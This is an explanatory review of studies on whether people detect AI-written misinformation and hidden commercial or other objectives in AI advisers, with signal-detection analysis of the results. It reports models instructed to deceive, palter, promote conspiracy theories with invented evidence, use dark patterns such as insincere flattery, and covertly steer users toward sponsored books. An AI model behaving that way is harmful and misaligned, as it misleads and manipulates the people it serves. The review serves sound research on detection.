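# How well people detect AI-generated misinformation and hidden motives in AI advisers, and whether detection gets harder as models improve

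## What does it mean to detect false or slanted AI content?

A *language model* is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict which words come next. After further training it can answer questions, write articles and hold a conversation, as ChatGPT does. Research on detecting AI deception examines whether people notice when a model's text is false or steers them toward someone else's goal. Most of its measures come from two older fields, the psychology of lie detection and the study of fake news.

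*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whatever the reason for its spread, and *disinformation* is misinformation spread deliberately. *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians* (2021), a mathematical paper, describes the purpose of disinformation as creating a bias in people's minds to affect their behaviour and decisions. Language models can produce both kinds. A model may state a falsehood because of an error it learned in training or because somebody instructed it to write a false news story, and the reader may see the same sentence in either case.

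An *AI adviser* is a language model that a person consults before forming a belief or making a choice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a national trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. An adviser may also have a *hidden objective*, a goal it pursues without telling the user. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as a system covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective. Sometimes the objective comes from a company's written instruction to the model, such as to promote certain products. It can also arise unintentionally in training, since methods that reward answers people like may end up rewarding *sycophancy*, which is agreement or flattery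 at the expense of accuracy.

### Who wrote it, whether it is true, and whose interest it serves

"Detecting AI deception" can refer to three judgments. *Source identification* is judging whether a person or a model wrote a text, as a teacher does when they suspect that a chatbot wrote a pupil's essay. *Truth discernment* is rating true claims as more credible than false ones, as when a patient believes the sound claims about a vaccine more than the invented ones. *Motive detection* is noticing that an adviser is steering toward a goal other than the user's, and identifying that goal. For example, a shopper might realise that an assistant keeps praising certain books because their publisher pays for it.

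Being good at one of these does not make someone good at the others. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) point out in *Can Humans Tell?* that a machine-written paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, although a test that offers only the answers "real" and "fake" treats it as such. A reader who rejects the story because they recognise the machine's style has identified the source correctly but misjudged whether the story is true. An "AI-generated" label helps readers identify the source but does not help them answer the other two questions.

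Truth and motive are harder to distinguish, because people tend to think of deception as lying. In a study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris. The researchers instructed the chatbot to describe one hotel warmly, in two or three sentences, as "a boutique gem", and to give the alternative exactly one plain sentence. The favoured hotel had the lower Google rating and the higher price. The chatbot could follow these instructions without saying anything false. This is an example of *slant*, which is selective emphasis, framing or omission that favours one conclusion without necessarily stating anything false.

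Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much of a model's steering takes this form. Each of 2,012 regular eBook readers chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated a fifth of the displayed titles as sponsored. Most participants chose with the help of a language model, and in some conditions the researchers told the model to push the sponsored titles. When simply told to persuade, the models attached caveats or dampening remarks to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. They also embellished the sponsored books with plausible claims about their reception that nobody could verify from the catalogue (43 points more often). Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for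 sponsored books, so a fact-checker would have missed most of the steering.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises Information Manipulation Theory, which predates chatbots. The theory holds that a message deceives by covertly violating the norms of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described: quality, quantity, relevance and manner. Only quality concerns whether what a speaker says is true, and the theory predicts that people deceive most often by omission.

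An adviser's motive also doesn't determine whether its advice is good. An adviser with no hidden objective can be wrong, and one with a hidden objective can recommend something good. Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship at random, so some of the sponsored books will have suited the people who chose them. A reader who notices the promotion has a reason to discount the praise but still doesn't know whether the book would suit them.

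### Four ways to measure detection

In a *forced choice*, participants see an item and must pick one of two answers. In *FakeNewsLab* (2021), 7,298 volunteers reviewed 20 news items on an artificial online news outlet and decided whether each was true or false. This method makes responses easy to count, but people who have no opinion must still choose an answer.

*Rating scales* let participants express doubt. Loth and colleagues asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments on two independent sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". A participant could therefore rate a text as both machine-written and legitimate. Truth discernment on such a scale is the average rating of the true items minus the average rating of the false ones.

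Conversations require other methods, because the false or slanted content may be in only one reply among many. Poonsiriwong and colleagues put a small flag icon beside the chatbot's messages, which participants could click at any time. Each of the 150 participants saw 28 replies, and the script called for a *dark pattern* in 10 of them. A dark pattern is a conversational tactic that steers people against their own interests, such as insincere flattery or the lopsided hotel descriptions. Four in five participants flagged none of the ten, though some may have noticed a push and not bothered to click. The scripted dark patterns also didn't always appear, because the chatbot worded its replies afresh for each participant. When two coders checked a sample, each found a dark pattern in only 45 of the 51 replies that should have contained one, so even a flawless judge would probably have scored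 somewhat below 100%.

*Questions afterwards* suit motive detection best, because the researcher can ask what the goal was. Smith and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what the assistant had been trying to achieve, before revealing its hidden objective. With this method, someone must judge which answers are correct. Salvi and colleagues used more closed questions. They asked whether participants had noticed any bias in the recommendations, and those who said yes picked the favoured books from a list. Their score was the share of picked books that were actually sponsored, and participants who had noticed no bias scored zero. The score therefore combines the ability to notice bias with the ability to identify what was favoured.

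### Why a prompt raises the measured rate

These methods differ in how strongly they prompt participants to look for deception, so results from a method that prompts strongly are not comparable with results from one that prompts weakly. A forced choice between true and false makes participants consider whether each item is true. A flag icon suggests that there may be something to flag. Even a question about bias at the end of the session is a hint, though it comes too late to change how participants read the conversation.

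The hint matters because people rarely assess the truth of a message spontaneously, as *Documenting the Truth-Default* (Clare, 2019) reports. Levine (2014) calls this the truth-default: people tend to presume that what another person says is basically honest. He regards the presumption as adaptive because it makes communication efficient. Whether people extend the same default to machines is a separate empirical question, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more vigilant with a machine while they are busy with a task such as planning a holiday.

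A prompt can also raise the number of false items people catch simply by making them guess. A participant who must answer "true" or "false" and tosses a coin will catch half of the false items, whereas they would catch none if they read the same items without being asked. Their ability has not improved, and they now also reject half of the true items, which a study that reports only catches will not show. Even when forewarned, participants in lie-detection experiments, who average 54% correct, still believe more often than they doubt, as Levine writes in *When to believe lies*, an essay for the online magazine IAI.

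### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to detect false or slanted content from their general tendency to flag items. It starts from the *hit rate*, which is the share of false or slanted items the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of true or honest items the judge flags.

The theory then pictures the judgment as follows. Every item gives the reader some impression of suspiciousness. False items are more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reader sets a threshold and flags whatever lies above it. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread:

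d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, z of 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reader flags false and true items equally often and so cannot tell them apart. The *criterion*, c, locates the threshold:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means a reader is reluctant to flag items, and a negative c means the reader flags them readily. Some papers define hits and false alarms the other way round. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, for example, a hit is a true item that the reader judges true. This reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

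Different factors affect discrimination, which is how well people tell true news from false, and response bias, which is their leaning toward calling news true or false. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that older adults had better discrimination, while people who found the news familiar leaned toward calling it true. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, accuracy on news headlines fell from 72.7% to 69.6% when participants had to hurry. Either poorer discrimination or a shift in bias could have lowered accuracy, but a signal-detection analysis traced the drop to discrimination.

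d′ can't be calculated directly for people who never flag anything, because z of 0% is minus infinity. A common fix, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applied to judgments of workplace hazards, replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items in the group. This can mislead when the two groups of items differ in size. Somebody who flagged none of the 28 replies in the Watchdog experiment would get a d′ of about 0.27, only because 10 replies were scripted and 18 were neutral.

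Lie-detection research mostly uses a simpler measure of leaning called *truth bias*, the tendency to judge messages true or honest whether or not they are. Levine computes it as the number of messages judged honest divided by the total number judged.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader flags 60% of false items and 30% of true ones. Then z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.30) is about −0.52, which gives a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about 0.14. This reader has some ability to tell false items from true ones and is slightly reluctant to flag. The same reader now goes through two collections of 1,000 items each.

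| | 500 false, 500 true | 50 false, 950 true |
|---|---|---|
| False items flagged | 300 | 30 |
| True items flagged | 150 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66.7% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of a reader who flags nothing | 50% | 95% |
| Truth bias (share of items accepted) | 55% | 68.5% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| c | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the second collection, more than nine in ten of the attentive reader's flags are on true items, and a reader who never flags anything is 25 percentage points more accurate. The attentive reader is the same in both collections, and only the *base rate*, the share of items that are false, differs. Accuracy and truth bias change with the base rate, while d′ and c do not.

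Experiments are usually close to the first column, and daily life may be closer to the second. Serota (2021) found that lies made up 7% of people's total communication, and almost 90% of those were little white lies. That figure may not apply to AI advisers, because it counts lies between people and leaves out slant. Dark patterns appeared in roughly half of the test conversations in a benchmark that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, but they are a much broader category than lies.

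Accuracy alone can therefore mislead in either direction. About 98% of the fragments in the study by Loth and colleagues were machine-generated, so a participant who always answered "machine" would have been right about 98% of the time without any ability to tell the difference. The researchers instead compared the average ratings of human and machine text. A constant answer cannot inflate that comparison, but the human average rests on few texts. Other studies report *recall* (the hit rate) and *precision* (the share of flags that are right), which need to be read together. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), participants marked biased words in statements. Baseline recall was 0.25 and baseline precision was 0.77, so they missed three quarters of the biased words, but most of their marks were correct.

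A study that includes no honest content cannot distinguish skill at detection from general suspicion. Loth and colleagues found two clusters among their participants: "Believers", who kept a high baseline of trust, and "Skeptics", who gave low trust to everything regardless of its origin. If a study showed the Skeptics only false articles, they would appear to be good at detecting them.

Several experiments on AI advisers don't adequately measure how often people see bias in honest advice. Smith and colleagues had all 488 participants talk to a manipulative assistant, and those who were warned about its tactics rated its advice as more biased. The warnings may have helped them see the manipulation, or may have made them more distrustful in a way that would have lowered their ratings of an honest assistant just as much. Salvi and colleagues promoted some books in every condition. Their unsponsored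 titles provide a partial check, because picking the wrong books lowers the score, but the study can't show how many people would have reported bias in a session that had none. Poonsiriwong and colleagues included neutral replies, but their main measure ignores flags on them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) has a more informative design. Its 1,035 participants talked either to an assistant meant to support their wellbeing or to one that subtly steered them toward an objective benefiting the system's owner, so the two groups' reactions can be compared.

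## Can readers tell that misinformation written by AI is false?

In most experiments, readers rate false news as less credible than true news, and it makes little difference whether a person or a language model wrote it. But the gap between ratings of true and false news is often small, and in a South African study there was none. Readers are worse at recognizing a falsehood when a model gives them reasons to believe it or argues for it in conversation.

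### Early comparisons

Two experiments used models older than ChatGPT. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2022) found that readers gave political messages from a GPT model as much credibility as messages by journalists, according to Loth and colleagues. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) found that participants rated false Twitter posts by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as more accurate than false posts by people. In a later experiment, by contrast, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) found that American readers believed fake news about COVID-19 less when AI wrote it, although they were about as willing to share it. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) contrasts the last two results and then reports its own comparison.

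Differences in average credibility between false posts written by people and by models are hard to interpret. A model's false posts might seem more accurate because the model writes more clearly, or because it happened to make a more plausible claim. To separate these explanations, researchers need a person and a model to tell the same false story. They also need to ask readers separately whether a post is true and whether a person or a model wrote it.

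### JudgeGPT: separate ratings for source and truth

Loth and colleagues collected their two-slider ratings of news fragments on a website called JudgeGPT, and have published several papers based on it. A companion program, RogueGPT, uses language models to write most of the fragments, in four languages, five styles and three formats. It stores the prompt and settings with each fragment, so the researchers can trace every judgment to the model that wrote the text (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, *Industrialized Deception*, 2026).

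In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues found that participants were poor at judging whether a human or a machine had written a text. Across 2,318 judgments from a reported 1,054 participants, average source ratings for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. The averages for the six models all fell between 0.44 and 0.55, on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint.

Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) correctly rated 65.8% of the legitimate AI-written items and 75.1% of the fake ones. A rating counted as correct if it fell on the right side of the midpoint. Treating "fake" ratings as detections gives a hit rate of 75.1% and a false-alarm rate of 34.2%, so d′ (sensitivity) is about 1.1 and c (response bias) is about −0.14. These readers could tell true from false fairly well and leaned slightly towards suspicion, whereas people in lie-detection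 experiments lean towards belief.

Some of that lean toward "fake" may come from the coding. The slider started at 0.5, and the researchers counted ratings of 0.5 and above as "fake". Unless they removed skipped ratings, those would have raised the score on fake items and lowered it on legitimate ones. Loth and colleagues also give an overall detection rate of 68.1% for fake content, which is hard to reconcile with 75.1% for AI-written fakes, because models wrote nearly all the items. The figures are therefore approximate.

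Participants' source judgments also varied with the truth of the text. They identified 58.6% of the fake AI items as machine-written but only 44.6% of the legitimate ones. Some may have taken dubious claims as a sign of machine writing and sound claims as a sign of a human journalist. If so, people confuse whether a text is true with who wrote it, even when they rate each on a separate slider.

Judgments that took longer than the median of 34 seconds were more often correct about whether an item was true (74.1% against 67.3%). Accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% over a participant's first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30. Neither result establishes a cause, because careful people may both take longer and judge better, and those who continued to a thirtieth item may differ from those who stopped early.

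#### Scores for each model

The published scores for individual models show whether readers thought a text was written by a human or a machine, not whether they thought it was true. In the table, 0 means "definitely human" and 1 means "definitely machine". The earlier figures come from *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which analysed 918 judgments from 154 participants.

| Model | *Eroding the Truth-Default* | *Interrupting the Chain* (95% interval) | Judgments in the latter |
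|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.200 | not listed | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.548 | 0.463 (0.430–0.495) | 324 |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.498 (0.464–0.531) | 343 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.442 | 0.519 (0.489–0.548) | 477 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.526 | 0.531 (0.505–0.558) | 532 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.580 | 0.543 (0.501–0.585) | 147 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.499 | 0.545 (0.517–0.572) | 532 |

The ranking is unstable. GPT-3.5-turbo had the second most machine-like score in the smaller analysis and the most human-like score in the larger one. GPT-4's 0.200 probably rests on few judgments, because the other six models account for 2,355 of the 2,438 judgments in *Interrupting the Chain*, leaving at most 83 for GPT-4 and the human-written items combined.

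#### One dataset, several papers

These papers draw on overlapping data, so they are not fully independent confirmations of the same result. *Can Humans Tell?* and *Interrupting the Chain* point to the same archived dataset. The test that compares the six models in *Can Humans Tell?* has 5 and 2,349 degrees of freedom, which implies 2,355 judgments. That is more than the paper's stated total of 2,318, but it equals the sum of the last column in the table above.

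The smallest sample probably overlaps too, because Loth and colleagues report the same three correlations (0.35, 0.29 and −0.10) for 154 participants in one paper and for 1,054 in another. With 1,054 people, a correlation of −0.10 would have a p-value of about 0.001. The reported value is 0.12, which fits a group of roughly 240. The figure of 1,054 is also doubtful. If every participant rated at least five fragments, as *Can Humans Tell?* states, there would be more than 5,000 judgments. The 1,054 may include people who registered but rated nothing.

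It is safest to treat the JudgeGPT papers as sharing one set of roughly 2,400 judgments, not as replicating one another. Two of them report a correlation of 0.35 between familiarity with fake news and accuracy about the source, so on this reading they aren't independent evidence that this familiarity helps people detect more. In *Interrupting the Chain*, however, Loth and colleagues found that familiarity correlated with suspicion (0.20) but barely with accuracy (below 0.12). Models wrote nearly all the fragments, so people could have identified the source more accurately just by being more suspicious.

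### The same story from a person and a model

Stefkovics and Gere ran the largest comparison of human and AI versions of the same news. In May and June 2025 they surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries, each of whom read eight short items about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Humans had written four of the items and AI the other four, with two real and two fake in each set. To make the AI versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a headline and asked for a similar title, some text elaborating on it and a photo. No participant saw both versions of a story, and they learned only at the end that AI had written some of the items.

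Participants rated real news 2.60 on average and fake news 2.15, on a scale from 1 ("does not seem real at all") to 4 ("completely real"). They judged 57% of the real items and 34% of the fake ones to be mostly or completely real. If lower ratings count as judgments that an item was fake, this gives a d′ of about 0.6 (a measure of how well people tell the two apart, where 0 is chance). Participants could therefore tell real news from fake, but not well. They were right more often about fake news (66%) than about real news (57%).

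Authorship mattered far less, with AI-written items averaging 2.40 and human-written ones 2.34. Among fake items, the AI versions scored about 0.05 points higher, and real items showed a similar or slightly larger advantage. GPT-4o's versions therefore seemed a little more credible whether or not they were true, which is different from making falsehoods harder to tell from truths. This also fits Spitale and colleagues' result for false posts, though the advantage here is tiny.

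The study's design limits what we can conclude from this near-tie. Local experts translated both versions into each country's language, which may have removed some differences in style between the person's text and the model's. The AI items came with synthetic photos, so the comparison involves images as well as text. GPT-4o also worked from existing headlines, so the experiment tested how well a model retells a human falsehood, and a model that invents its own might do better or worse.

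Men, older people, the highly educated and those who did well on a test of cognitive reflection told real from fake news better, with a larger gap between their credibility ratings of the two. The test measures whether people check an intuitive but wrong answer. The gap didn't vary with political ideology and was much the same in countries that border Russia or Ukraine as elsewhere. Every group rated the human and AI versions similarly. The meta-analysis of misinformation studies also found that older people told real from fake news better.

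### When the fake is a small change to a true article

In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) used longer and subtler texts. They had GPT-4o turn each of ten true articles from South African outlets into a fake that kept the tone and most of the content. In one true article, a police commissioner accuses senior colleagues of links to a criminal syndicate. The fake repeats this but adds unnamed insiders who attribute the accusation to a personal vendetta over a missed appointment.

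All 89 participants rated all 20 articles from 1 ("definitely fake news") to 5 ("definitely true news"). The fake articles averaged 3.37 and the true ones 3.27, so truth discernment was slightly negative. Participants could have noticed that two articles told the same story differently, but the average ratings show no sign that this helped.

The researchers compared 56 South Africans with 33 people of other nationalities and measured how far each group's ratings lay from the ideal. South Africans came closer on true articles and strayed further on fakes, which Schlippe and colleagues describe as better recognition of true news and worse recognition of fake news. The group averages suggest a simpler account:

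| | True articles | Fake articles | True minus fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 | −0.08 |
| Other nationalities | 2.92 | 3.19 | −0.27 |

South Africans trusted both the true and the fake articles more, which raised their score on the true ones and lowered it on the fakes but did not help them tell the two apart. Schlippe and colleagues also attribute this pattern to higher trust. The remaining difference between the groups, about 0.2 points, is too small to support a conclusion from so few people and only ten stories.

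Participants also marked what had influenced each rating. South Africans cited personal knowledge equally often in right and wrong answers (15.5% each). The other participants relied more on writing quality, and cited it more often when they were wrong (26.9%) than when they were right (22.1%). Local knowledge may not have helped because the invented details were private motives and anonymous sources, which someone who follows the news could not have checked from memory.

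### Does recognising AI authorship make a text less credible?

If readers distrusted text they recognised as AI-written, recognising it would give them some protection against AI misinformation, but they would also doubt accurate AI text. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*. Each of 99 Polish students read one of three versions of a dialogue about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One version was accurate, one made unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one used invented science, such as muscles producing electromagnetic fields that realign neural pathways.

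Students rated the accurate dialogue 5.30 out of 7 for credibility, the moderately pseudoscientific one 3.73 and the extreme one 3.36. The accurate dialogue's rating was clearly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

When asked afterwards who had created the dialogue, 61.6% of the students recognised that AI was involved, 28.3% thought both speakers were human and 10.1% were unsure. The three groups gave nearly identical credibility ratings, averaging 4.11, 4.18 and 4.10 respectively. However, more of the students who read the accurate dialogue recognised AI, which could hide a tendency for students who recognised AI to give lower ratings. A rough correction based on the reported averages suggests that they rated a dialogue about 0.2 points lower than the others did, but this difference is too small to distinguish from no effect in a sample of 99.

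Because the researchers asked about authorship only after the credibility ratings, some students may not have thought about AI while rating. A conclusion people reach when asked may also affect them differently from a label they see in advance. Stefkovics and Gere cite two experiments in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people believe them less, even when the headlines were true or human-written. The Polish study still suggests that readers who spot an AI author don't automatically become sceptical.

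Rządeczka and colleagues also measured *intellectual humility*, the readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong. Students with more of it rated the pseudoscientific dialogues lower (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but not the accurate one (−0.04), and they were no better at recognising AI. With only 33 students per dialogue, the evidence that these correlations really differ is weak.

### False explanations

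Readers may also ask an AI system whether a claim is true, and its answer can be deceptive. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises an experiment in which nearly 600 people rated true and false headlines, then received feedback from either an accurate or a deceptive AI system. Some saw only a true-or-false verdict, while others also saw an explanation.

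In the preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), deceptive AI explanations lowered participants' accuracy by 14 percentage points compared with no feedback. The explanations made false headlines more believable and true ones less so. They also changed beliefs more than honest explanations or deceptive verdicts without an explanation. Honest explanations may have had less effect because honest feedback often confirmed what people already thought.

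Deceptive explanations influenced participants less when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reason given had nothing to do with the headline. Readers can notice this fault without knowing any facts about the topic, so it is easier to catch than a false but relevant reason. In some cases, people who felt sure of their own knowledge were more influenced by the misleading explanations, as MIT Media Lab reports.

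### Conversations that promote conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that could also respond to a person's doubts. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that the researchers had instructed either to promote the theory or to argue against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and those the model had misled learned of it only afterwards. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

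In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version gave similar results in the second study (up 11.9, down 12.9). On average, participants were about as easy to mislead as to correct. Arguing against the theory had an advantage only in the largest shifts. In the first study, it moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promoting the theory.

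#### How participants rated the misleading model

In the first two studies, participants gave the misleading model better ratings than the truthful one. In the first, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the truthful model's, and said that it was more collaborative and told them more they hadn't heard before. Their trust in generative AI also rose more after they talked to the misleading model. Both models had been arguing for an assigned side, and participants rated them about equally biased, near the middle of the scale.

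Agreement may explain part of this. Participants had chosen theories they found half believable, and a model that supports such a theory is more pleasant to talk to than one that challenges it.

A pooled analysis of all four studies in the same paper found the opposite, with participants rating the truthful model 0.23 standard deviations higher overall. This analysis counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. Both results can be true only if the pattern reversed sharply in the later studies, and the paper's discussion repeats only the result that favours the misleading model. In either case, the differences are too small for users to judge from their impression of a model whether it is misleading them.

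#### Misleading people with true statements

For the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracy theories dropped by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it complied, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. Participants were therefore sensitive to the quality of the evidence, but they couldn't tell during the conversation which evidence was invented.

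Checking individual claims would not have fully protected participants either. In the quarter of promoting conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first study and 11.5 in the second. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, a form of slant that uses true statements to create a false impression.

The fourth study used four newer models, with permission to invent evidence:

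| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims was the most persuasive. The models differed in many other ways, but this result provides no evidence that readers resist a conversation more when it contains more falsehoods.

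Participants were more cautious about what they would post publicly. Conversations with Claude and Grok each raised the share who would post in favour of the theory by less than nine percentage points, and neither increase was statistically significant. When the models argued against a theory, that share fell by about 24 points. People may have kept some doubt that the belief scale didn't capture, or they may have worried about their reputation. An immediate correction brought belief in the theory below its starting level.

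### Why the results differ

Readers' knowledge of the topic probably explains much of the variation between studies. The gap between ratings of true and false text was about 32% of the scale for the extreme pseudoscience in the Polish study, 15% for the European war news and slightly below zero for the South African articles. Most students know enough biology to doubt that muscles realign neural pathways with electromagnetic fields, but few readers know whether a police commissioner bears a grudge. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure about the theory in question, so their results might differ for firm believers or sceptics.

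The way researchers choose their texts also matters, because careful selection makes AI text look more convincing than a model's typical output. Schlippe and colleagues reviewed every fake to make sure it was plausible, whereas JudgeGPT draws fragments at random from a large pool written under varied instructions. Rządeczka and colleagues cite a similar effect in source identification, where people found AI-written text especially hard to recognise if a human had picked the best examples. Human-written fakes go through selection too. The European study drew partly on known misinformation sources, whose stories may have survived because people found them believable.

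Only some of the experiments test whether AI authorship itself makes a difference. Stefkovics and Gere compared human and AI versions of each story and found almost no difference. The South African, Polish and conspiracy studies had no human-written falsehoods for comparison. They show that people believe false text written by a model, but a skilled human writer might have been as convincing with the same material.

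Longer texts could be easier or harder to recognize as false, because they contain more statements that might reveal the falsehood but also more detail that makes them seem well supported. The conversations about conspiracy theories contained about 35 claims each, far more than anyone could check while chatting, and the model could answer objections as they came up. The tasks also differed, as JudgeGPT and the news surveys asked people whether each item was real, while Costello and colleagues asked what people believed about the theory, without prompting them to look for falsehoods. None of these experiments varied length or the prompt to look for falsehoods while keeping the claim the same, so the effect of each is unknown.

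## Can people tell when an AI adviser is pursuing someone else's goal?

People usually can't tell. In the book-choice experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias after a chatbot strongly promoted sponsored books, and fewer did when the chatbot tried to hide the promotion. Those who noticed could mostly identify the sponsored books. Experiments with harmful advice suggest that harm may make steering easier to notice, but most participants in those experiments still mentioned no concern.

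### A choice of books

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had already reported experimental evidence that conversational AI can steer consumer behavior without detection. According to Salvi and colleagues, early experiments like this one used simple binary choices or constrained laboratory settings. Salvi and colleagues therefore built something closer to a real shop, with a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles.

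The participants all lived in the United States and expected to receive the book they chose. Three quarters used AI assistants at least a few times a week. When a participant told the chatbot what they wanted, a search tool found the five closest matches and randomly marked one as sponsored. If promotion had no effect, people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The experiment had five conditions:

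- In the search condition, participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, without a label.
- In the chat placement condition, a language model found the books and showed the sponsored one first, with its normal catalogue description.
- In the open persuasion condition, the researchers told the model to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and not to be afraid of being explicit. They also told it never to mention sponsorship or its own intent, so only its manner was open.
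- In the labelled condition, the model had the same instruction to persuade, but participants received a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label beside the promoted books.
- In the concealed condition, the model had to persuade people without arousing suspicion.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant in a chat condition to one of five models. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek v3.2).

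| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Correct picks among those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 402 | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 403 | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Open persuasion | 404 | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled | 400 | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed | 403 | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

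Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to what people chose. When the chatbot was told to persuade them, the share who picked a sponsored book more than doubled. When it concealed its persuasion, that share was about 20 percentage points lower, but still 14 points higher than with placement alone.

The first three conditions ran in January 2026 and the last two in February, with new participants. Comparisons between open persuasion and the labelled or concealed versions therefore depend on the two groups being alike. That is plausible because the researchers recruited both in the same way, but randomisation doesn't guarantee it.

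### Noticing bias and identifying the books

Because participants who reported no bias scored zero, the detection score equals the share who noticed bias multiplied by how accurately they then picked out the favoured books. For open persuasion it breaks down like this:

0.223 (noticed) × 0.801 (correct picks) ≈ 0.179

People therefore failed mainly at noticing. If the 22.3% who noticed had identified the books perfectly, the overall score would have risen only to 22.3%. If everyone had noticed and then done as well as this group, it would have been about 80%. That 80% is probably too high, because the people who noticed may have been unusually observant or met an unusually pushy chatbot.

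The survey did not ask the other 77.7% to guess which books the chatbot had favoured. Some may have sensed that it favoured one book but not thought of this as bias. A forced guess would have shown whether they had noticed anything.

Many participants chose a sponsored book without reporting any bias. When the chatbot persuaded openly, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and 22.3% noticed the persuasion, so at least 38.9% chose one and noticed nothing, even if everyone who noticed also chose one. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the minimum was 26.1%. Many of these people might have picked the same book anyway, since about a quarter of participants did so when the chatbot merely showed it first.

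The score also doesn't show whether participants recognised the motive. Someone who picked the right book from the list knew what the chatbot favoured, but might have thought, for example, that it was overrating a bestseller, without realising that anyone stood to gain from the sale. The share of people who understood the commercial motive could be lower than 17.9%.

### No honest chatbot for comparison

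Every condition promoted some books, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people report bias when there is none. The chat placement condition comes closest. The models there described sponsored and other books in almost identical language, yet 10.7% of participants reported bias. Their picks for which books were sponsored were right 37.6% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but this group had only 43 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 52%. In the search condition, people who reported bias did hardly better than chance. Many of these reports may have been guesses, or complaints about something else, such as too many books from one genre.

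If we count the 10.7% as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for concealed persuasion. The criterion c is about 1.0 and 1.1 respectively, so people were very reluctant to report bias. The true sensitivity is probably somewhat higher, because the sponsored book came first in the placement condition and some of the reports there were correct.

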